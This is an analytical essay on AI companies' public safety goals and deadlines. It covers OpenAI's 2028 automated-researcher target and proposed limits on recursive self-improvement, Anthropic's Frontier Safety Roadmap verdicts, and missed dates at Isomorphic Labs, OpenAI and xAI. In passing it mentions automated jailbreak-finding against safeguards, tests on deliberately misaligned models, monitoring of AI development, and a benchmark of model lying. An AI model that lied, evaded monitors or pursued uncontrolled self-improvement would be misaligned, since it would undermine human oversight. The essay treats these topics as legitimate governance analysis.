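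He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against dangerous AI, though he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness. He also cited competition. OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stressed that this did not mean he thought the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

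OpenAI's position is consistent, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still believe that slowing down alone would only put a less careful competitor in front. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them slows down. OpenAI has set a date for its project but has only expressed hope for a slowdown. Its position would be more useful if it said what it would accept in exchange for a later date. It could, for instance, offer to delay the automated researcher by a year if named competitors made the same delay and let outsiders check.

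### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each new capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both in a commentary with the same title.

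Altman and Brockman argue for the limits because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make this commitment.

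They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. If the ones that actually came next had an average probability of 1 in 8 (using the geometric mean), the model's perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

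Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is a poor guide to whether a system can do research. An agent could become much better at planning experiments and recovering from mistakes without predicting ordinary text any better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had to pause in July.

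Downes called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is too dismissive, because having to demonstrate safeguards before each step could cause long delays. But a limit that rises with a company's confidence restrains the company only if someone else decides whether that confidence is justified.

The proposal makes the March 2028 target more conditional but doesn't change the date. If companies agreed on a limit that the automated researcher would exceed, then under its own principles OpenAI should keep to the limit and give up the date. No such agreement exists yet, so OpenAI has kept its target. It softened the target in June, restated it in September and attached conditions to it. It does not appear to have announced a later date.

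### How others have used the target

In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that the industry had about eighteen months, until March 2028, to agree on the safety standards that Pachocki said did not yet exist. The article thus treated OpenAI's target for finishing a system as a deadline for making that system safe.

Most of the political debate concerns the kind of system OpenAI wants to build, regardless of who builds it first. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as explaining that a pause would mean stepping on the brakes, whereas pacing means not attaching a giant rocket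 engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. An automated researcher that improved its successors would be one such engine.

Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He linked to Pachocki's essay as evidence that this was happening across the industry, and concluded that companies should pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all". He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

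In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait has more effect as AI research gets faster. The table below assumes that work on each generation starts only after the wait for the previous one has ended.

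| Time needed to build the next model | Generations a year without a wait | Generations a year with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the research went. The wait would cut the number of generations by about a third if each model took 180 days to build, but by 90% if each took 10 days, so it would have the most effect in the kind of explosion that OpenAI's critics fear. A company might get around it by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Legislators would also have to decide what older models and human researchers could do during the wait. Such a law would let OpenAI meet its March 2028 target but would limit how quickly the company could use the result.

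Some members of Congress would go further. Reason reported in November that Representative Greg Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Like Amodei's proposal, a ban would apply to every company and concern the kind of work OpenAI's target describes. The legality of OpenAI's automated researcher might then depend on how much supervision it had, so the words OpenAI added in September could matter in court.

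OpenAI could build an automated AI researcher earlier or later than March 2028. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. According to the article, such data do not show when AI will fully automate AI research. Models did much worse in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. A government that treated March 2028 as the earliest possible date could be unprepared if OpenAI or a competitor built an automated researcher sooner.

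### Does announcing the date do more good than harm?

The case for announcing the date is that people can't oppose a plan they don't know about. Pachocki had described March 2028 as an internal goal, so OpenAI was apparently working towards it anyway. If so, keeping the date secret would have left the public uninformed without making anyone safer. The announcement also led OpenAI to publish figures on its progress, and the company now says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

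But a public date can also make a project harder to stop. Employees organise their work around it, investors expect the company to meet it, and competitors may decide they have to match or beat it. Amodei sees a similar problem with his strategy for Anthropic. He believes a leading company is better able to get others to adopt good safety practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

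It is hard to show that OpenAI's announcement sped up its competitors. The Information reported in 2025 that an automated researcher had been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI for quite a while, so the race had begun before anyone published a date. In the best-documented response by a competitor, Amodei cited Pachocki's account of recursive self-improvement in an argument for slowing down. This is not strong evidence that the date was harmless, because a company that sped up in response to OpenAI's target would have little reason to admit it.

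On balance, OpenAI was right to publish the goal. It gave the public a warning they would not otherwise have had, and competitors probably learned little that they had not already guessed. But the warning is useful only if people can act on it. OpenAI says that democratic choices should decide whether it proceeds to RSI, and no public body yet has the job of making that choice. Until one does, OpenAI should publish the safeguards that must be in place before it gives an automated researcher control over experiments on new models, and let outside evaluators decide whether they are good enough. It should also set dates for those safeguards, well before March 2028, and agree to delay the automated researcher if they are late.

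## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its record of changed dates

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It keeps a public log of what happens to the goals, and by early December 2026 it had announced eight verdicts on them.

### What the goals replaced

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in the third version of its RSP. Under the earlier if-then rules, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. From the second version onwards, GovAI explains, an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

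The third version dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, it still promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.

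The dated goals are meant to fill part of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), they are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company will "openly grade" its progress. It hopes they will force progress on work that needs "collaboration (and in some cases sacrifices)" from several departments and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These obstacles can delay safety work even at a company that wants to do it.

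Anthropic can change the goals whenever it likes. It promises only to "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This promise concerns the company's motives, so outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it. A company that is having trouble with a goal can usually find other useful work for its staff, and could give that as its reason for changing the goal.

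The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover any changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, so the next is due by the end of February 2027 and should discuss the goal that the company retired in October. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic published its grades but not that the grades were accurate.

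### When the goals become firmer

Anthropic words several goals more firmly for when its models reach a threshold for automating research. It says it "will" then complete its ambitious security projects, monitor all its critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically and outperform its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. It also says it will report on this work and have at least one independent expert review the report.

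Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. In February, it required a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that overall AI progress has doubled its previous rate, with automation a plausible and substantial cause and further acceleration likely.

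Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 18.

The July definition also excludes a case that some readers might have counted. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old rate. Progress would be twice as fast as without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

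METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, which is close to the second condition, although the low end of its plausible range was 1.3 times. Anthropic makes the decision.

Even past the threshold, the commitment is weaker than the word "will" suggests. Anthropic can still change the Roadmap, and a footnote describes the list as an overview of plans made elsewhere, not additional plans. For example, Anthropic retired the alignment goal from the Roadmap in October, but version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December, still requires systematic alignment assessments at the threshold.

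### What happened to each goal

The table combines the log with Anthropic's archive. It covers every goal that has received a verdict, with the promised follow-up to the data retention report counted separately.

| Goal as first stated | First target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select and begin "1-3 project(s)" on ambitious security ideas | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed, with two projects begun (2 April) | Met |
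| Write "a comprehensive internal report" on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed on 29 March (announced 2 April) | Met |
| Publish "a new goal" based on the report, or announce that there would be none | Six weeks after the report | None given | No new goal (5 May) | Openly withdrawn |
| Share "a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | None given | Fulfilled by a published framework (8 July) | Met |
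| Complete the first phase of a project on working under "extreme security practices" | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September (5 May); "broadly achieved" (19 October) | Moved, then met under a later definition |
| Develop a prototype of "provable inference", which links outputs to the model that produced them | 30 September 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved", under a new name (19 October) | Met under a later definition |
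| Keep Claude's constitution "up to date", check training data against it and assess models' alignment | 1 October 2026 | High for most of the assessments, moderate for the rest | Partly reworded (10 July); retired (19 October) | Partly replaced, then openly withdrawn |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the "collective abilities" of all bug-bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October (announced 19 October) | Met |

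Anthropic met four goals, met two under a definition it supplied later, and openly withdrew two. It also moved one date and replaced part of one goal. It recorded a decision on every goal, so none lapsed. This is clearly better than OpenAI's silence about its 2023 alignment goal.

The four successes are less impressive than they look, because three of them required Anthropic only to start projects, write a report or publish proposals, which a company can do simply by deciding to. The four goals other than these three and the data retention follow-up depended on difficult research or engineering. Anthropic met one of those four early, met two on looser terms and retired one.

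#### The jailbreak goal

The strongest result came from the automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with people who took part in bug bounties between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's safeguards. In the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

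Luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparisons overlap because each question appears three times, but even if they count as only eight independent comparisons, a system with an even chance of beating the best human in each would win all eight about once in 256 attempts.

This may not have been the test Anthropic set. The company had promised to judge whether the system's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty participants. Beating the best submission on each question shows that the system finds strong attacks, but hundreds of people together might still find a wider variety of weaknesses. Anthropic judged that the system passed the test as written and plans to publish more detail, which could settle whether it did.

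#### The security projects

Anthropic delayed the first phase of its extreme-security project by four and a half months. This is less serious than it looks, because Anthropic had originally written that each project should answer its main questions within six months, and the new date still fell within that period. Anthropic also attributed the change to early discussions, which had made it doubt that one part of the approach would be practical in the next year or two.

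For almost three months, Anthropic's Roadmap page gave another date for this phase, 15 September. In July the company corrected it to 30 September, calling 15 September a typing error. Readers could tell that this was not a second extension because the log had given 30 September since the day of the first one.

The October verdict is harder to match to the goal. The first phase was defined fairly precisely as an inventory of what such a system would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and had also built prototypes, though the first phase did not strictly require prototypes. It did not clearly say whether it had finished the analysis. It also acknowledged giving little attention to one element of the wider project because it had prioritized other work.

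On the second project, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves it unclear whether anything was missing. It had built a working prototype but dropped the word "provable" from the project's name, saying the word suggested a narrower approach than the project needed. The change may be sensible engineering, but Anthropic announced the broader aim only when it graded the project, so an outsider can't tell whether the prototype would have met the original aim.

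#### The policy and data retention goals

A week after the target date for its policy goal, Anthropic said that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. The log omits the framework's publication date, so readers can't tell from it whether the framework was on time. Anthropic also said in July that it would set a new policy goal, and in October it set two.

In its summary of the data retention goal, Anthropic said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on its report. The details below the summary also allowed it to announce that it would set none, and it did so. Anthropic was already starting a major project on the subject and thought that "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure to finish it without a public date.

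#### The alignment goal

The retired alignment goal had several parts, and Anthropic did most of them. It kept the public constitution current, used it to assess its models, and included interpretability evidence in all its recent reports on new models. It also tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended".

That shortfall was in a part of the goal where Anthropic had high confidence. It had written that its existing practices were "already fairly similar" to what the goal required. It was less confident about interpretability, where it reported no shortfall. But it had originally wanted interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and it did not say in its verdict whether that happened.

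Anthropic ran the planned check of its training data at first, but stopped doing it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later repeat found nothing either. Stopping was reasonable if the check would have found a problem had there been one. Anthropic could test this by planting bad examples in the data, but no such test appears in the log.

Anthropic retired the goal while it reflects on "which goals are most effective for alignment". That is different from being unable to do the work, so retiring the goal does not clearly break the promise about weakening goals. However, Anthropic did not explain why it had tested its alignment arguments less than planned. If the team ran out of time, being unable to do the work was at least part of the reason.

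Since 19 October, the Roadmap has had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none specifically for alignment, although the policy calls for concrete plans in all four areas. Anthropic still promises to keep the public constitution up to date, and it still lists systematic alignment audits among the things it expects to have done by the time AI can automate research.

### Which verdicts outsiders can check

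Outsiders can check two of the eight verdicts from public documents. They can read the policy framework, although they may disagree about whether it is ambitious, and they can confirm that Anthropic announced its decision on data retention in time. They can partly check a third verdict, on alignment, because the constitution and the reports on new models are public, but they can't see the training data or which version of the constitution Anthropic used in training.

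For the other five, they have to take Anthropic's word. The company has good reason to keep the details of its security work private, since they could help attackers, but it could show them to an independent expert who would publish only a verdict. The jailbreak goal would suit this approach particularly well because it has a success test and a human comparison group.

Employees provide some protection against a misleading verdict. All full-time staff can read the unredacted Roadmap and compare it with what the company tells the public. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's staff had much less protection in 2024, when departing employees risked losing their equity if they criticised the company.

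In July, Anthropic reduced staff access to the Risk Reports, in which it must account for missed goals. It had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive.

### What falls due by July 2027

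| Date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies |
| 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse of Anthropic's products with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of them |
| 1 January 2027 | Move "toward" comprehensive records and AI monitoring of the company's critical AI development |
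| 15 January 2027 | Publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not |
| 1 July 2027 | Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

Anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic publishes the two policy documents on time. Anthropic can meet the January policy goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it has none, so it will miss the goal only if it publishes neither on time. EconoTimes' headline, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), mentions only the framework, so some readers will think Anthropic has missed the goal if it publishes an explanation instead.

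The monitoring goal is even easier to meet, because almost any progress would count as moving "toward" comprehensive monitoring. The RSP is stricter, since it requires Anthropic to "achieve" comprehensive monitoring once its models reach the research threshold. If they reach it in early 2027, as Anthropic thinks they could, the company might meet its dated goal and still not meet the RSP's requirement.

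People could also disagree about whether completing 60% of the security improvements would count as a "strong majority". Not all of Anthropic's revisions have made the Roadmap easier to meet. In October, it expanded this goal to include two areas of security that matter more as it builds its own data centres, but kept the July 2027 date.

### The case for goals over commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record. The old policy, by contrast, required Anthropic to do whatever would make the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how.

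The highest levels of security illustrate Karnofsky's point. Anthropic cites a study in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought this left staff with the poor options of gambling on projects that would probably fail, or making ordinary improvements and hoping that the requirement would not apply soon.

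A commitment can also direct effort to the wrong work. Karnofsky thinks the old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, perhaps at the expense of many small, unglamorous ones. The date change in May is an example of the flexibility he wanted, because it freed staff to make broad improvements to security.

Karnofsky thinks pausing unilaterally is the hardest part of the old policy to defend. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous capability would produce clear evidence and persuade governments to act. Instead, its evidence on biological weapons fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. He expects that a company pausing on such evidence would look alarmist while its competitors carried on.

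He also rejects the idea that a policy means nothing if the company can revise it. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, a year before it took effect. That is a fair defence of the policy as a whole, but the Roadmap is much easier to change. Anthropic moved the date of its security project 33 days after setting it.

The Roadmap's first year gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. The jailbreak goal was ambitious, achievable and specific, and Anthropic finished it early. But outsiders cannot tell whether the public date made a difference, because researchers might have built the system just as quickly without one. The alignment goal is harder to reconcile with his argument, because Anthropic fell short on part of it despite the forcing function, even though the goal was close to what the company already did.

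### Broken promises and self-grading

Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have kept a commitment that had stopped making sense, and he credits it for announcing the change in advance. He objects that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions, so the company should accept that they will trust its next promise less.

He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear". After version 3 of the policy appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that they would never change.

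Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most influence in a political environment worse than it had expected. Habryka answered that a company can't work this out by making firm commitments, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but he wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy. People can do that and still trust the company less. If Anthropic can abandon a commitment whenever it finds a better plan, outsiders who rely on the commitment are relying on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic calls the new targets goals, which at least makes this clear from the start.

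Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reached a more favourable view in their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They then considered three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind when it paused, keep it but use the escape clause instead of pausing, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks and plans. They preferred the last because they thought it better to be honest than to keep a commitment Anthropic would not follow.

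They were still concerned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and that other companies would copy its weaker commitments without the added transparency. They suggested Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its Roadmap goals. OpenAI's compute pledge shows this would work only if Anthropic defined what counted and let an outsider check. The minimum should also apply to the Roadmap as a whole, because a separate minimum for each project could have prevented Anthropic from moving people to more useful security work in May.

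Anthropic could also keep the research results as goals but commit firmly to having an outside reviewer grade them. Karnofsky's arguments against rigid commitments have little force here, because appointing a reviewer does not require a scientific breakthrough or put the company behind its competitors. He is cautious about outside reviews in general, however, because a reviewer with access to secret information could make an unreasonable criticism that Anthropic could not fully answer in public. That risk is smaller when the question is narrow, such as whether an automated system beat human participants, than when it is whether the whole company is safe.

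### Whether the goals address the main danger

In his second post on version 3, Mowshowitz objected to what Anthropic had chosen to work on. He thought better security, monitoring and jailbreak testing were good precautions but did not address the central danger of automated research, runaway recursive self-improvement. A company could meet every goal on the list and still not know whether it was safe to continue.

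Anthropic partly answered this in October, when it added the goal on the pace of AI development. It wrote that automated research could move too fast for safety measures or governance to keep up, and that speed could become an important risk. But the goal is to publish advice for governments, and nothing on the Roadmap limits how quickly Anthropic may use its own models to build better ones.

Mowshowitz also feared that, without a commitment to pause, Anthropic would stop maintaining its practical ability to do so. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and by July its policy included a statement that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the abandoned commitments in October, Amodei defended the change as necessary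 flexibility.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having committed to do so in advance. But halting general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them internally, which are the activities that matter most for recursive self-improvement. In April, Mowshowitz pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The pause is only six days old, so it is too early to know whether it will meet those conditions.

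## Three dates that passed: drug trials, a tool for creators and a safety framework

Anthropic logs changes to its Roadmap, but most companies keep no such record, so outsiders have to notice when a date passes. Isomorphic Labs planned to have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. OpenAI was due to deliver a tool for creators "by 2025", and xAI was due to deliver a revised safety framework in May 2025. Only Isomorphic's target is a research goal, since OpenAI's tool was a product and xAI's framework was a document, but enough time has passed to see what each company did after its deadline.

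### Isomorphic Labs' first clinical trials

Isomorphic Labs is Alphabet's drug discovery company. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he runs both companies. On 21 January 2025, he told a panel in Davos that he hoped Isomorphic would have drugs designed by AI "in clinical trials" before the year was out. He added, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg Law, *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025).

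It is much easier to tell whether this goal was met than Amodei's interpretability goal or OpenAI's research intern goal. A clinical trial tests a drug in people, after preclinical work in the laboratory and usually in animals. The company needs a regulator's permission and has to recruit volunteers or patients, which means many outsiders know when a trial begins. People could argue about whether a drug enters a trial when the regulator agrees or when someone takes the first dose, but Isomorphic had reached neither point by the deadline.

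In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then president of Isomorphic Labs, said the company was preparing for human trials (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). In January 2026, again in Davos, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of the year. Reuters described this as a one-year delay in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). That spring Murdoch's successor, Max Jaderberg, told a London audience that human studies were near but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead.

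In May 2026, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" when he gave the original date and had meant preclinical trials, which Isomorphic had begun (Quartz, 2026). He declined to name the drug or the disease. The company still aimed to reach clinical trials before the end of 2026.

If Hassabis did mean preclinical work, Isomorphic may not have missed its goal. People do misspeak on panels, and the two terms are similar. But the corrected goal is far less informative, because any company developing drugs does preclinical work and outsiders can rarely see when it starts. Murdoch was also talking about human trials six months after the Davos panel. Bloomberg's headline announced drug trials "this year" from the first day, and Isomorphic could have corrected it with one email, but the correction came almost 16 months after the original statement and more than four months after the deadline.

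The new date is now in doubt too. On 17 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $5 billion. Hassabis would not give Bloomberg an updated target for trials (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). He said Isomorphic was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) wrote that its preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose which drug it would test first or when dosing would begin.

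Isomorphic could be on track with its submissions and still not start trials this year. In the United States, a company normally has to wait 30 days after filing before giving a new drug to anyone. If Isomorphic had not filed there by the start of December, it is probably too late to begin an American trial this year. It could still meet the second date if it has already filed or if it starts in another country. But a chief executive who expected to meet that date within six weeks would have had little reason to avoid repeating it.

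The delay itself is not shameful. A company should not rush a drug into human trials because its chief executive named a year in Davos. Hassabis could have said in January 2026 that the drugs were not ready, and few people would have blamed him.

### OpenAI's Media Manager

Website owners can ask companies not to collect their pages for AI training through a file called robots.txt. This doesn't help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), published on 7 May, acknowledged the problem and announced a tool called Media Manager. Creators would use it to tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether the company could train on them. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025," OpenAI wrote.

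Media Manager was a product, but OpenAI said building it would require "cutting-edge machine learning research". The tool would have to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, including works that other people had quoted or remixed. OpenAI could therefore have had a good technical reason for being late.

OpenAI also had reasons to announce the tool early. Aviya Skowron, head of policy and ethics at the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2024) that Media Manager was a response to European law, which generally allows companies to mine copyrighted works for data unless the owner opts out. The tool might also have answered some of OpenAI's critics and helped the company in copyright disputes, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025).

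The news site TechCrunch reported in early January 2025 that OpenAI had missed its deadline for the opt-out tool. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), a blog post, quotes the report, in which a former employee said, "I don't think it was a priority," and did not remember anyone working on it. Another source had discussed the tool with OpenAI but had heard nothing recently. *OpenAI Misses Opt-Out Tool Deadline*, a rewrite of the same report, adds that Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer involved in the project, had become a part-time consultant in October. OpenAI's press office confirmed the change by email, but the company had given no recent update on the tool.

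If research difficulties had caused the delay, former staff would probably remember people struggling with them. One former employee's memory is weak evidence about a large company, but together with OpenAI's silence it suggests that managers had assigned few or no people to the work.

TechCrunch also noted that "by 2025" could include all of 2025, the same ambiguity as in Amodei's "by 2027". On that reading, OpenAI still had a year left when the press declared the deadline missed. The tool does not appear to have come out by the end of 2025 either.

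In its announcement, OpenAI still says it "is developing" Media Manager, with a goal of 2025, and does not mention a delay or cancellation. If OpenAI has not cancelled the tool elsewhere, the goal has lapsed. OpenAI could have told creators whether to keep waiting by adding a dated sentence at the top of the page.

That would have mattered because they had other options, though not very good ones. Artists could fill in forms asking OpenAI to leave their work out of future training data, and website owners could block its crawler, according to DesignRush. An illustrator who put off the forms, expecting a better tool, could have had more work used for training in the meantime. It is hard to know how many people waited. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against training AI on creative work without permission, noted the missed date on 1 January 2025 but thought creators would probably have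 rejected Media Manager anyway.

### xAI's safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their models. One was xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot. On 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft Risk Management Framework and wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months."

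The draft needed the update because it applied only to future models "not currently in development" and xAI had not yet chosen its safety limits. For example, the draft gave the limit for a test of practical virology as "X%", with 15% as an illustration. The best models of the time scored 35.4% on that test.

Three months from 10 February is 10 May. xAI also published a copy dated 20 February with the same promise, which would move the deadline to 20 May. It missed both dates. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out the missed date in a blog post within days. TechCrunch then reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* that the company had not acknowledged the deadline on its official channels.

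Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released the new model in July without a safety report. This meant the delay mattered in practice. If Grok 4 was already in development in February, the draft did not apply to it, and the document that might have covered it was two months late.

The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the 10 May deadline, and its introduction does not mention the delay. It improved on the draft in some respects. It covered xAI's current models, described filters that block help with particular steps towards biological and chemical weapons, and set two actual limits. Models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and their rate of lying had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

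Other parts became weaker. The draft listed six public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, each with a placeholder for a limit, but the final version set no limits on the public tests it kept. The limit on restricted questions may be more useful, since that test measures whether the safeguards work, but the questions are xAI's own and outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The draft also said that xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent, seriously harmful event. In August this became "may notify", and only if xAI decided it was warranted.

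AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little and that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI's limit for that test is generous, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI had offered the same limit as an example in February and did not tighten it in the extra months.

Meeting a deadline for a document does not show that the document is good. xAI could have met its May deadline by changing a few words of the draft, and the Midas Project would have had no missed deadline to report. The delay drew attention to the framework, which deserved scrutiny whenever it was published.

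### Who noticed, and how the companies responded

| | Isomorphic Labs | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | Media Manager | Revised safety framework |
| Deadline | 31 December 2025 | Start or end of 2025 | 10 May 2025 |
| Who drew attention to the miss | Hassabis, by giving a new date, and Reuters | TechCrunch and Newton-Rex | The Midas Project, then TechCrunch |
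| Company's response | New date after 20 days; said he "misspoke" after about 19 weeks | No update on the tool when the press reported the miss | Published after 102 days |
| Position in December 2026 | New date 25 days away, not reaffirmed in November | No sign of the tool | Delivered late, revised since |

xAI's miss was the easiest to see. The company had given a period of exactly three months and would have had to publish the document, so anyone with a calendar and a web browser could check. Media Manager's absence was nearly as obvious, but the wording of the date left room for argument. With Isomorphic, outsiders could not be sure what was happening inside the company. It was Hassabis who made the delay clear, when he returned to the event where he had announced the original plan. Annual conferences are useful in this way, because a reporter can ask the same person the same question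 a year later.

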